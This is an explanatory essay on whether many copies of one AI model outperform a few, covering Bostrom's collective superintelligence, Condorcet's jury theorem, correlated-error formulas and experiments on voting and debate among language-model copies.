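# Whether many copies of one AI mind would be more powerful together than a few minds

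## What counts as a copy, a collective and more power

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. A laboratory can run the same file ten times at once, or ten million times if it has enough chips. Each running process is a copy, or instance, of the model. People who think about advanced AI disagree about what is gained by running more copies.

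Some think extra copies of one model add little power. The copies share the same knowledge, habits of reasoning and blind spots, so they mostly think the same things and tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians call such errors correlated, and combining the copies' answers does not remove them. On this view, a handful of copies can already achieve most of what any number could. After that, a laboratory would gain more from a different or better model than from another million copies.

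Others reason from large human organisations, which can do things no single person can. Copies can split a problem, work on the parts at the same time and share what they find, so enough well-connected copies might together amount to a superintelligence even if no single copy were cleverer than a person. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) lean this way in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system about as capable as the median human on most cognitive tasks. They think it likely that large enough groups of such systems would have superhuman capabilities, "at least in a quantitative sense", but leave open how much a group of near-identical copies gains from working together.

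### Four kinds of copy

The word "copy" covers several arrangements, and people on the two sides often have different ones in mind.

- Copies with the same weights and the same context. The context is everything the model has in front of it: instructions, documents, the conversation so far. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the computer then draws one at random. Two copies can therefore write different answers to the same question, but only because the draws came out differently.
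- Copies with the same weights and different contexts. One copy gets the instruction to criticise, another gets half of the documents, a third gets a calculator. They would all respond alike if they swapped places.
- Copies that have since learned different things. Each may keep notes on its own work, so that after a month their memories differ while the weights stay the same. Or the laboratory may train each one further on its own experience, which changes the weights. Strictly speaking the results are then no longer copies of each other, though any of them can serve as the original for a new batch. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a specialist in this way and then starting as many of it as the work requires.
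- Different models, with different weights from the start. These are not copies at all, and they matter here as the alternative on which a laboratory could have spent its chips.

A collective is any set of copies or minds that work on a common task or whose outputs somebody combines. A uniform group consists of copies of one model in the same set-up, while the members of a mixed group differ in model, instructions, information or tools. A thousand copies of one model can therefore form either kind. The sceptical argument is strongest against uniform groups. The case for large numbers nearly always needs a mixed group, because dividing up a task means telling each copy something different. However, Genewein and colleagues say the specialisation in today's AI collectives is often superficial, since it tends to consist of one general-purpose model with different prompts.

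### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Much of the optimistic view's vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a post from an online reading group on the book, summarises the relevant chapter, which describes three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot, and it need not be fast. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact. It does best on tasks that break into parts, and adding members or organising them better improves it.

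Bostrom held that the three forms differ in what they can do directly but have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually produce the others. A group of copies that cannot solve some problem might therefore still design a better model that can.

Bostrom's threshold for collective superintelligence is high. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Collective superintelligence*, the system must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Current cognitive systems include companies, scientific fields and arguably humanity as a whole, so a thousand copies that together outdo every individual human would not qualify, since a large company already does that at many things. Bostrom used the early twenty-first century as his baseline, and he remarked that present-day humanity might look close to superintelligent by Pleistocene standards.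 Tying a definition to a date is a little awkward, but without one the threshold would rise every time human organisations got better tools.

Genewein and colleagues set a similar standard and quantify it. To count as artificial superintelligence, a system has to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it has to do so perhaps ten times faster. A group of copies could therefore be far more capable than any person and still fall well short of what Bostrom or Genewein and colleagues would call superintelligent.

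### Five meanings of "more powerful"

In the reading-group post's example, a better baker might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes, or bake better cakes. A larger group of copies may be more powerful in five ways. It may reach the same result sooner. It may produce more output. Its combined answer to a question may be right more often. Its best answer may be better, provided that somebody can pick it out. Or it may solve problems that no small group could solve, however long the small group worked.

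Suppose a laboratory wants to prove a mathematical conjecture and gives the job first to 10 copies of a model and then to 10,000. The effect of adding copies differs for each meaning of "more power". (The figures that follow are invented.)

Adding copies increases speed only up to a point. Part of the job is to check 400 special cases, each of which takes one copy an hour. Ten copies would finish in 40 hours, while ten thousand would finish in one hour, with 9,600 of them idle. A thousand times as many copies therefore makes the work only 40 times faster, and adding more would not speed it up further. Output can increase more than speed. If the laboratory has a long list of unrelated conjectures, every copy has work to do and the number of attempts per day rises a thousandfold.

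Now the laboratory asks each copy whether the conjecture is true and takes a majority vote. If the copies erred independently, and each was right more often than wrong, a vote of 10,000 would be far more reliable than a vote of ten. But if the conjecture holds in all the small cases and fails in some enormous one, the pattern that misleads one copy will mislead most of them, and a vote of 10,000 will be about as unreliable as a vote of ten.

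A larger group can help a great deal when only the best answer matters. Suppose each copy has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a valid proof. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 1% with ten copies and about 99.995% with 10,000. This only helps if the laboratory has a verifier, a procedure that can tell correct answers from wrong ones, such as a program that checks proofs line by line. Without one, the laboratory can't tell which of the 10,000 attempted proofs are the ten or so valid ones.

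Finally, suppose the proof needs an idea that no copy would ever reach on its own. Each copy's chance of success is then zero, so 10,000 separate attempts fail just as ten do. Extra copies could help only if they build on each other's partial results and reach a proof that ten copies would not find in any amount of time. The two views disagree most about whether this happens. On the other four meanings, they differ mostly about how much extra copies help.

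### What makes a comparison fair

The reading-group post makes an argument that bears on the phrase "in any amount of time". A collective needs a task that splits into parallel parts, usually has more communication overhead than a faster single mind, and cannot finish any one part as quickly. So a comparably fast single mind should be able to do whatever a collective can do, at least as well. The post considers the counterexample that groups bring a diversity of knowledge and approaches, and replies that a single fast system could also vary its approach between attempts. This seems right, but it assumes that the single mind can abandon its first approach.

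If the argument holds, a large group should be compared with a small group that has more time. Ten thousand copies working for an hour use a thousand times as much computing as ten copies working for an hour, so if the larger group does better, the extra computing may be the whole reason. A fair comparison gives both sides the same total computing. It compares the 10,000 copies with ten copies that work for a thousand hours, about six weeks, or with a few copies of a stronger model that needs more computing to run. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) distinguishes between scaling up, which uses the whole computing budget to make one agent stronger, and scaling out, which uses it to run more agents in parallel. (An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, often with tools.) Which is better depends on how quickly a single agent improves with extra computing,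 and that differs between tasks.

A small group does better than a large one on at least one kind of task. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model that repeatedly checked and revised its own solutions to competitive programming problems beat one that generated many solutions in parallel at every token budget, scoring about 0.49 against 0.45 at 160,000 tokens. The parallel runs took less time. The gains from revision eventually levelled off, however, and the best results came from combining the two methods, with sixteen rounds of revision in each of up to sixteen threads.

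*AIRA_2* (2026), which deals with AI agents that do research, offers a formula for this trade-off:

$$P(N,t) = 100\cdot\frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = \alpha\,\log(\gamma t+1)\,\log(\beta N+1)$$

Here P is performance on a scale up to 100, N is the number of agents, t is the time they run, and α, β and γ are constants to fit to the data. Each logarithm grows more slowly as N or t increases, so it is wasteful to spend the whole budget on more agents or on more time. For a fixed budget N × t, P is highest where βN = γt, which is usually a mixture of the two. However, *AIRA_2* assumes that P approaches 100 as N grows without limit, so the formula cannot show whether some tasks are beyond any number of agents.

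*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) also found that a mixture did best. It divided 100 agents, all running the same fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, into teams of various sizes. Teams of some intermediate size did better than either 100 agents working alone or a single team of 100. When the agents worked alone, the first 20 brought 60% to 94% of the gain that about 100 brought, depending on the task. The score in that case is the best that any agent achieves, so adding an agent can never lower it, but the gains still shrank early. The paper also reports that teams of ten overtook GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, at equal cost. That comparison is less clean because the small model's cost is based on computer time and the OpenAI model's cost on what OpenAI charges per token.

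Without a comparison of this kind, even a spectacular result is hard to interpret. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about the flow of fluids, came from a group of roughly ten thousand agents running at once, and that nobody attempted the problem with a single agent. The researchers also moved agents between problems and carried insights from one group to another. The proof may have needed ten thousand copies, or ten copies might have found it given a few years. The larger group's speed is a real advantage when a laboratory needs an answer quickly, but being faster is different from being able to solve more problems.

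### The scale in dispute

Ten thousand is small next to the numbers people expect. In the introduction to their report, Genewein and colleagues give the example of a laboratory that can run 1,000 AGI instances at the outset. It could run 10,000 after one year and 100 million after five if its effective compute, which is raw computing power adjusted for gains in software efficiency, grew tenfold each year. They get the tenfold figure by multiplying three yearly growth factors, 1.5, 2.5 and 3, and rounding the result down from 11.25.

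The illustration also assumes that models stop improving while effective compute keeps growing, so that all of the growth can go into running more copies. If models keep improving, laboratories will presumably spend much of the compute on stronger models instead. There will also be fewer copies if money, chips or electricity run short. Some of the growth in effective compute comes from buying more hardware, so the 100 million copies would cost more than the original thousand.

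*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a higher estimate. It puts the growth of AI cognitive labour at 25-fold a year, from tenfold growth in effective training compute and 2.5-fold growth in the computing that runs the models. At that rate, 1,000 instances would become nearly 10 billion in five years. However, much of the growth in training compute reflects better models rather than more copies, so counting all of it as extra copies overstates their number. The paper puts growth in the supply of effective human researchers at 4% a year at most, or about 22% over the same five years.

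Genewein and colleagues add that the computing power for 100 million instances could instead run 1 million instances a hundred times faster. The faster instances would be better for a problem that does not divide well.

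## Why shared errors limit what similar minds add

Whether 100 million copies of an AI would be much more useful than a hundred depends a good deal on how often the copies make the same mistakes.

1. A group that combines its members' answers does better than they do because their errors cancel. One member guesses too high and another too low, or a majority outvotes the few who slipped.
2. Errors cancel only if they differ. If everyone guesses 20% too high, so does the average.
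3. Similar minds tend to make the same errors, and copies of one model are about as similar as minds can be.
4. Therefore a group of copies soon gets rid of the errors it can get rid of, and after the first few members, further copies add almost nothing.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) similarly argues that members of a human committee gain little from talking to each other if they already know the same things and reason in the same way.

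The AI version of the dispute came up on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion titled *why do people think intelligence will be easy*. One participant argued that brain-like algorithms on computer chips would soon outdo human civilisation, because they would allow a civilisation of billions of John von Neumanns (a mathematician famous for his brilliance) who could clone themselves at will and think faster than people. Another replied that a group of identical von Neumanns would not be very useful, because human groups outdo individuals by specialising, and the von Neumanns would first have to put effort into retraining. The first participant thought this would take little effort. A von Neumann who wants to build a chemical factory could make a dozen clones and send one away for a few months to learn chemical engineering, another to learn accounting and a third to learn industrial automation.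 So the two mostly disagreed about how easily identical minds can become different, and neither argued that a billion von Neumanns who all know the same things would be very useful.

Elsewhere in the discussion, someone proposed that two robots are twice as smart as one. Another person replied that Garry Kasparov beat the world team at chess, in a game where thousands of people voted on each move. The first person then explained that they had meant twice as many thoughts per second for twice the money, and doubted that doubling the money would buy a robot twice as clever. Most of Kasparov's opponents played far worse than he did, so the game suggests that a large vote may not make up for a lack of skill. It is weak evidence of how a thousand Kasparovs would do against one.

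### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out in 1785 how errors cancel in a vote. His jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, which a group settles by majority. It assumes that every member has the same probability p of being right, that p is above one half, and that the members are right or wrong independently of each other. It follows that the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and that its chance of being right approaches 100%. (The theorem considers only odd group sizes, to avoid ties.)

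If voters err independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time with three voters, about 75% with 11 and about 98% with 101.

A human committee that grows often has to take in less able members, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this can make it less reliable. A laboratory that adds copies of one model avoids this problem, because copies in the same set-up are all equally able.

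Sceptics challenge the independence assumption. Voters who never communicate may still not be independent, because their votes can have causes in common. Twelve jurors who hear the same convincing liar may all reach the wrong verdict without exchanging a word. Likewise, if something in a model's weights makes one copy misread a question, all the other copies have it too.

### How many minds a group is worth

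Averages are the easiest case. Suppose N minds each estimate some quantity. Each estimate has an error with variance σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread), and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two minds, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. Adding up the N variances and the N(N−1) covariances gives the variance of the average error:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\rho\sigma^2}{N^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\bigl[1+(N-1)\rho\bigr]$$

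For independent minds the variance would be σ²/N, so correlation inflates it by the factor in square brackets. The statistician Leslie Kish introduced this factor in 1965 for surveys whose respondents come in clusters and therefore resemble each other. Dividing N by it gives the effective number of minds, the number of independent minds whose average would be equally precise:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

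As N grows, this approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it. If ρ is 0.3, 30% of the variance in each mind's error comes from something all the minds share, and 70% is specific to that mind. Averaging enough minds removes the 70% but not the 30%. An average of 3.3 independent minds would also have 30% of the variance of one mind, so no number of these correlated minds can be worth more than about 3.3 independent ones.

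| Minds in the group | Effective number if ρ = 0.3 | Effective number if ρ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 48 |
| No limit | 3.3 | 50 |

When ρ is 0.3, the sceptics are right, because 21 minds already reach nine-tenths of the ceiling and the other 979 in a group of 1,000 add little. When ρ is 0.02, it takes 441 minds to reach nine-tenths of the ceiling. The formula therefore supports the claim that gains level off, but whether they do so after "a few" minds depends on ρ.

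Similar results are well established outside AI. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that a set of information sources with related errors is worth only as much as some smaller number of independent sources. They mainly studied normally distributed errors.

Votes are more complicated than averages. The political scientist Krishna Ladha extended Condorcet's theorem to correlated votes in 1992. According to Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Ladha showed that the theorem's conclusions still hold if the average correlation stays below a bound that gets tighter as the jury grows. A correlation low enough for the guarantee to cover a jury of five may therefore be too high for a jury of five hundred.

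### Where the correlation between copies comes from

Some people would object that separate copies are uncorrelated because the computer makes fresh random draws for each one. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applies Kish's formula to groups of language models and says that independent sampling has zero correlation (ρ = 0) by construction.

On any single question, copies of a model given the same prompt all have the same probability of answering correctly, say 0.3, and each answer is an independent draw. Someone who already knows that probability learns nothing about the second copy's answer from seeing the first one fail.

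But the probability differs between questions, and the person asking usually doesn't know what it is. Over a whole set of questions, a mistake by one copy is a sign that this is a question on which the model leans the wrong way, so the other copies have probably made the mistake too. The correlation across questions is

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_q)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

where p_q is the probability that a copy answers question q correctly and p̄ is the average of p_q over all the questions. If the model is equally reliable on every question, ρ is 0. If it always gets some questions right and always gets the rest wrong, ρ is 1 and a second copy is useless.

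Take a test on which every question has two options. On 60% of the questions each copy is right with probability 0.8, and on the other 40% with probability 0.3. Call these the easy and the hard questions. A single copy scores 60% on average. With larger groups, the majority does as follows:

| Copies voting | Right on easy questions | Right on hard questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
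| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 63.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 7.8% | 62.4% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 2.6% | 61.0% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

A group of five copies does best, but it beats a single copy by only three percentage points. Seven copies do almost exactly as well as five, and an unlimited number does no better than one. If each copy had been right 60% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote of 101 copies would have been right about 98% of the time.

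As more copies vote, accuracy rises towards 100% on the easy questions, which the model usually gets right, and falls towards zero on the hard ones, which it usually gets wrong. The gains come first because the model's chance of being right is further from one half on the easy questions (0.8) than on the hard ones (0.3), so a small vote is enough to settle the easy ones. Larger votes then add little on the easy questions but keep lowering accuracy on the hard ones.

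The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general tension between independence and competence. Making votes independent requires holding fixed everything that influences them all, such as misleading evidence. But once the misleading evidence is fixed, the voters are no longer more likely to be right than wrong. The encyclopedia recommends a version of the theorem that assumes only that voters are competent more often than not. More exactly, a probability of 0.5 + ε of being right must be at least as common as one of 0.5 − ε, for every positive ε. Larger groups are then more reliable, but their reliability approaches a limit below 100%. That limit is the share of questions on which the facts favor the right answer, plus half the share on which they favor neither answer.

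The test above does not meet even this weaker assumption, because a probability of 0.3 occurs on 40% of the questions and 0.7 never occurs, so accuracy falls after the fifth copy. If the hard questions had a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.3, the assumption would hold, and accuracy would climb steadily from 56% to 60%.

### Voting with real models

Actual language models can show the same rise and fall. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, the same multiple-choice questions many times and took the most common answer. On one test set, AVERITEC, which contains 500 claims to fact-check, accuracy rose and then fell as the number of answers per claim increased from 2 to 1,000.

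Chen and colleagues attribute this to the mix of easy and hard questions. They call a question easy if the winning answer would be right with an unlimited number of votes, and hard if it would be wrong. On one easy claim, the model gave the correct verdict 67% of the time. On one hard claim, it was correct 34% of the time but gave a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a large enough vote was almost certain to choose that wrong verdict. When they measured the two kinds of question separately, accuracy rose with more votes on the easy ones and fell on the hard ones.

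They also give a formula for the best number of votes when there are two options and two levels of difficulty. For the 60/40 test above, it gives 5.96, which fits the table. Their printed conditions for when accuracy should rise and then fall seem to contain an error, because they imply that accuracy in that test would keep rising forever. A laboratory could estimate the best number of votes for its own questions from a small sample.

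Accuracy can fall at first and then recover as more copies vote. This happened when Chen and colleagues simulated a mix of easy questions, each with a 0.65 probability of a correct answer, and hard ones with a probability of 0.1. The model is wrong so often on the hard questions that accuracy on them drops after adding only a few copies, while accuracy on the easy questions rises more slowly. Someone who tried only three or five copies would wrongly conclude that voting was harmful.

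### What the effective number leaves out

In the 60/40 test ρ is 0.25, so the effective number of minds can never exceed four. As the group grows, its accuracy returns to 60%, which is lower than four independent minds would achieve by voting. Bertalanič and Fortuna use an approximation that similarly equates a large group with a few independent minds. It treats the number of correct votes as normally distributed and wrongly predicts that accuracy in this test will level off at about 66%.

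The trouble is that average accuracy and ρ do not determine how a vote turns out. Suppose a model is right with probability 0.9 on 40% of the questions and 0.4 on the rest. Its average is still 60% and its ρ is still 0.25, yet a very large vote gets only 40% of the questions right. Kaniovski proves the general point. Even if every juror is equally competent and every pair equally correlated, many different patterns of voting fit those numbers. In one family of patterns that he describes, positive correlation makes the jury worse, and enlarging the jury can do harm up to a certain size and good beyond it. In another family, correlation has no effect on the jury's accuracy at all. (The first family allows only weak correlation in large juries, at most 0.002 for a jury of 1,001, so its good news about size would not apply to strongly correlated copies.)

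The effective number can also understate how accurate a group is. If a model is right with probability 0.9 on 95% of the questions and 0.6 on the other 5%, its ρ is about 0.04, so the effective number of minds cannot exceed about 24. But each copy is more likely to be right than wrong on every question, so a large enough majority vote gets all of them right. For voting, I would therefore put more weight on the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is wrong than on ρ.

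 That share sets the limit which a vote approaches, whatever the correlation happens to be.

### When the correlation changes with group size

So far ρ has stayed the same however large the group is. Bertalanič and Fortuna allow it to change, and model it as

$$\rho_N = c\,N^{-\beta}$$

where c is a positive constant and β says how fast the correlation falls as the group grows. Putting this into Kish's formula gives three regimes.

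- Hard ceiling (β = 0). The correlation does not change, and the effective number never exceeds 1/c.
- Sublinear (β between 0 and 1). The effective number keeps growing, roughly as N^β/c, but each new member adds less than the one before.
- Linear (β of 1 or more). The correlation falls so fast that the effective number grows in proportion to the group.

The value of β makes a very large difference in large groups. With c at 0.3, a thousand minds are worth 3.3 independent ones if β is 0, about 18 if β is 0.25 and about 770 if β is 1. A million minds are worth 3.3, about 105 and about 770,000, respectively.

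When the members of a uniform group answer separately, there is a ceiling on how many effective minds the group can provide. Each new copy is as correlated with the others as they already are with each other, so the average correlation does not fall. To keep growing past any ceiling, the group needs new members that resemble the existing ones less and less. Using a few different models raises the ceiling but does not remove it. Suppose a group consists of three models in equal numbers, with a correlation of 0.6 between copies of the same model and 0.2 between copies of different models. Bertalanič and Fortuna's formula for such groups puts the ceiling at 3.0 effective minds, however many copies are run, compared with 1.7 for copies of one model.

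Communication can lower the ceiling further. In their model of copies that read each other's answers, each round of discussion removes a fixed fraction of the remaining disagreement. If the correlation starts at 0.3 and each round removes a fifth of the disagreement, the correlation reaches 0.64 after three rounds, and the ceiling drops from 3.3 to 1.6. But the model tracks agreement, and copies also come to agree when the ones that were right persuade the others. A low effective number after discussion may therefore mean the group has settled on the correct answer.

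### How well the premises hold

Errors must differ to cancel, so it matters how many wrong answers are available. When a question has two options, everyone who is wrong gives the same answer, but when it has many, the wrong answers may scatter. The vote on the hard fact-checking claim failed because 56% of the answers agreed on one mistake. If the incorrect answers had been spread over a dozen possibilities, with none above 10%, the correct verdict would have won with its 34%. Copies that are usually wrong can therefore still be right as a group, and tests with two options make them look worse than they would on a problem whose answer is, say, a six-digit number.

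Copies share only some of their errors. They have the same biases but make different random mistakes, which voting is good at removing. A laboratory can also vary the biases somewhat by giving each copy different instructions or documents, and it could have each copy gather its own evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of doctors who each run a separate test on the same patient. If the tests were independent and each more likely right than wrong, the majority result of enough tests would almost certainly be correct. The encyclopedia describes full independence as implausible even with separate tests, and copies would be even less independent because they would interpret every result in the same way.

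How many copies it takes before the gains stop depends on the questions as well as on the model. To use invented figures, the same model might have a ρ of 0.02 on routine arithmetic, where it makes occasional slips, and 0.5 on a disputed point of history that its training data got wrong. Measured correlations between AI models come from particular models on particular tests. Sceptics can draw a general conclusion about copies only if ρ is high on the questions that matter most. The formula alone doesn't establish that, but it seems plausible for questions at the edge of what a model can do, since those are the ones on which it is most likely to favour a wrong answer.

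The premise that applies to the fewest cases is that groups do better by cancelling errors. Averages and votes work this way, but groups can also gain by searching for a proof with a reliable checker or by dividing up special cases, and wrong answers can't outvote a right one in either case.

Shared errors still matter in a search, because copies that all tend towards the same wrong approach will waste many of their attempts on it. They matter more if the checker is another copy. Chen and colleagues tested a version of voting in which the language model first discards the answers it labels as wrong. Here too, more calls raised accuracy on some questions and lowered it on others, because a question stays hard whenever the model's most common wrong answer also passes its own filter.

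## Experiments in which copies of one model vote, debate or imitate each other

Researchers can measure how much copies duplicate each other by running one model many times on the same questions. Some have also let the copies read each other's answers and revise their own. Every copy gets the whole task, which is either a short question with a fixed answer or a choice between arbitrary options. These experiments therefore test the sceptical argument where it should be strongest, and they are a poor guide to what copies could do by dividing up a long job. Most of the models are also small or date from 2023 and 2024, and are much less capable than the best current ones.

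### Thirty copies with and without discussion

Bertalanič and Fortuna ran groups of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on three sets of questions. The first has 724 difficult questions on subjects such as college physics and formal logic, and the second has 198 graduate-level science questions. Both are multiple choice, with four options per question. The third has 1,017 hard arithmetic word problems with numerical answers. They repeated the experiment with two other small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B.

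Each copy first answered alone and then had two chances to revise its answer. Before revising, it read one of three things:

- Debate: the current answers of all the other copies, with their brief reasoning.
- Self-correction: its own previous answer, laid out as if a teammate had written it.
- Noise: answers that copies had given to other questions, so the text looked right but had nothing to do with the problem.

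The self-correction condition measured how much a copy gained from reconsidering without teammates, and the noise condition measured the effect of just having more text to read. The most common final answer counted as the group's answer.

To measure how much the copies in a group differ, Bertalanič and Fortuna mainly use

$$N_{\text{ans}} = 2^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_v f_v \log_2 f_v$$

where f_v is the share of copies whose final answer is v. Thirty copies with the same answer count as 1 mind, an even split between two answers counts as 2, and thirty different answers count as 30. The table shows the results for 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B. To get the "by correctness" column, I put their measured correlations into the effective-number formula.

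| Questions | Condition | Effective number, by answers | Effective number, by correctness | All 30 copies give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, four options | Debate | 1.12 | 1.08 | 30% |
| | Self-correction | 1.21 | 1.14 | 24% |
| | Noise | 1.37 | 1.25 | 14% |
| Science, four options | Debate | 1.15 | 1.10 | 48% |
| | Self-correction | 1.29 | 1.20 | 35% |
| | Noise | 1.76 | 1.49 | 11% |
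| Arithmetic | Debate | 1.79 | 1.10 | 26% |
| | Self-correction | 6.10 | 1.43 | 3% |
| | Noise | 6.44 | 1.39 | 2% |

The answer-level number does not measure accuracy, so its fall from about six minds to fewer than two in the arithmetic results is not by itself a strong case against debate. Agreement on a right answer lowers the number just as much as agreement on a wrong one, so a group of copies that were always right would score exactly 1. Thirty copies with thirty different wrong answers would score 30. On a four-option question, the number can't exceed 4.

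The correctness-level number avoids some of these problems because it depends on whether the copies are right on the same questions. On arithmetic, it is 1.1 after debate and about 1.4 without peer influence. So most of the "six minds" reflected different wrong answers, and the loss from debate was much smaller than the first measure suggests.

On the four-option questions, the copies were already very similar in the first round, before they had read anything. The correlation between two copies' correctness was 0.96 on the general questions and 0.92 on the science questions, far above the zero that Bertalanič and Fortuna assign to independent sampling. At those correlations, thirty copies that never communicate are worth less than 1.1 independent minds. A single copy got only 30% of the science questions right, barely more than the 25% it would get by guessing, but the copies mostly failed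 on the same questions, so they were sharing mistakes rather than guessing at random. The experiment used a fairly low randomness setting when sampling the model's answers, and a higher one would presumably have made the copies less alike.

### Why discussion produces agreement

Suppose 20 of 30 copies think the answer is 42. Each of the other ten reads 20 messages in favour of 42 and a few in favour of anything else, so it has many prompts to switch to 42 and few to switch away. Bertalanič and Fortuna assume that each message with the most common answer gives a dissenting copy the same small chance a of adopting it, and that copies already in the majority stay there. Once most of the group agrees, disagreement shrinks as

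$$d_\tau \approx d_0\,(1-a)^{k\tau}$$

where d is the chance that two randomly chosen copies disagree, k is the number of teammates each copy reads and τ is the number of rounds. Only the product kτ matters, so reading four teammates for three rounds should have about the same effect as reading two for six rounds. In groups of ten on arithmetic problems, those two arrangements did produce similar agreement, between 0.66 and 0.69 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The prediction works less well after a single round and on questions where the copies start far apart.

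Copies switched to the most common answer far more often when they debated than when they only reviewed their own answers. In groups of 30 on arithmetic, 41% of the copies that started with a different answer had adopted the most common one by the end of a debate, compared with 3% under self-correction. On the general questions, the figures were 62% and 24%.

Moving towards the majority helps when the majority is right. In groups of ten on arithmetic, copies that were wrong switched to a correct majority answer 79% of the time, while copies that were right switched to a wrong one 24% of the time. On the general questions, the figures were 89% and 60%. The rates probably differ because a copy can check a calculation it has just read, but has less basis for judging which answer is right when several other copies contradict it on a question in econometrics or accounting.

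Debate improved the copies' answers on balance, but no more than self-correction did. On arithmetic, accuracy rose from 10% for a single copy to 26% for 30 copies after debate and 28% after self-correction. On the general questions, it rose from 55.5% to 57.9% after debate and 58.7% after self-correction, and on the science questions, from 30.3% to 31.8% after debate and 31.3% after self-correction. None of the gaps between debate and self-correction is statistically clear, but debate needed roughly ten times as much input text because every copy had to read the other 29 copies' answers.

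Debate made unanimous mistakes much more common without lowering accuracy. When 25 copies in a group choose the same wrong answer, the group's vote is already wrong, so accuracy doesn't fall if the other five join them. The lost dissent would matter more to a laboratory with a verifier, because one copy with the right answer would be enough.

When Bertalanič and Fortuna took a vote on the first-round arithmetic answers, larger groups did no better than small ones, so the improvement on arithmetic depended on the second round. Their prompt may exaggerate that round's value, because they asked each copy to write its answer before its reasoning, which meant the first answer came before the copy had worked anything out.

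The effective number was even lower for stronger models. Measured by their answers, 30 debating copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a larger version of the same model, counted as 1.24 minds on arithmetic, compared with 1.79 for the smaller version. Five copies of Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, counted as 1.02 on the general questions, and 30 copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite counted as 1.04 on arithmetic. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that stronger models need fewer debating copies. That may be good advice, but these figures do not show that stronger models share more errors, because copies that are nearly always right will nearly always agree. Qwen3-8B, for example, got 87% of the questions right on its own. The strongest model in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 81% and 97% alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna did not run it in groups, because their formula predicted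 that extra copies would add almost nothing.

### Voting compared with debate

A debate usually ends in a vote, so a group that debates may beat a single copy only because it votes. To separate the two effects, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, gave seven sets of questions to groups of five copies and compared a vote on the copies' first answers with a vote after two, three or five rounds of debate. In one form of debate, every copy read all the others' answers. In another, each copy read only some of them, and in a third, a central copy collected the answers and wrote a new one.

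| Average accuracy over the seven sets | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote of five copies without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best version of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Worst version of debate | 65.5% | 56.7% |

On these averages, voting accounts for all of the gain, and debating first reduces it. However, Qwen's result depends heavily on one set of simple arithmetic problems. Voting raised accuracy on that set from 81% to 99%, while five rounds of debate in which every copy read all the others lowered it to 67%. Without that set, Qwen averages 73.2% with voting and 73.4% with the best version of debate. Llama still scores about two points higher with voting than with debate.

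Choi and colleagues tried nine versions of debate, and at least one beat the vote on five of the seven sets with Qwen and on two with Llama, by one to four percentage points. With nine versions, the best will sometimes win by luck. They also report two different scores for the same debate on formal logic, one above the vote and one below it. Still, debate may have a small advantage on medical and common-sense questions, where several versions beat Qwen's vote. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, which they tried on two sets, debate and voting scored about the same.

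Voting helped Qwen most on problems where wrong answers can take many values, which fits the earlier point about scattered errors. Qwen gained 18 points on simple arithmetic and 7 on school mathematics, but at most 5 on the other sets. Llama gained at least 5 points on every set, perhaps because it made more random mistakes. Voting also needs the right answer to be the most common one. A single Qwen copy got 87% of the school mathematics problems right, but only 10% of the harder problems that Bertalanič and Fortuna used, where a vote on the first answers did not help.

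Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation of why debate adds so little. Each copy's belief is like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The copy draws a ball to decide what to say, and after each round it adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer it has read. If 60% of the balls in every urn have the right colour, then on average 60% of the added balls will too, so the expected share stays at 60%. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. Some groups drift towards the right answer and others away from it, but over many questions the drifts cancel.

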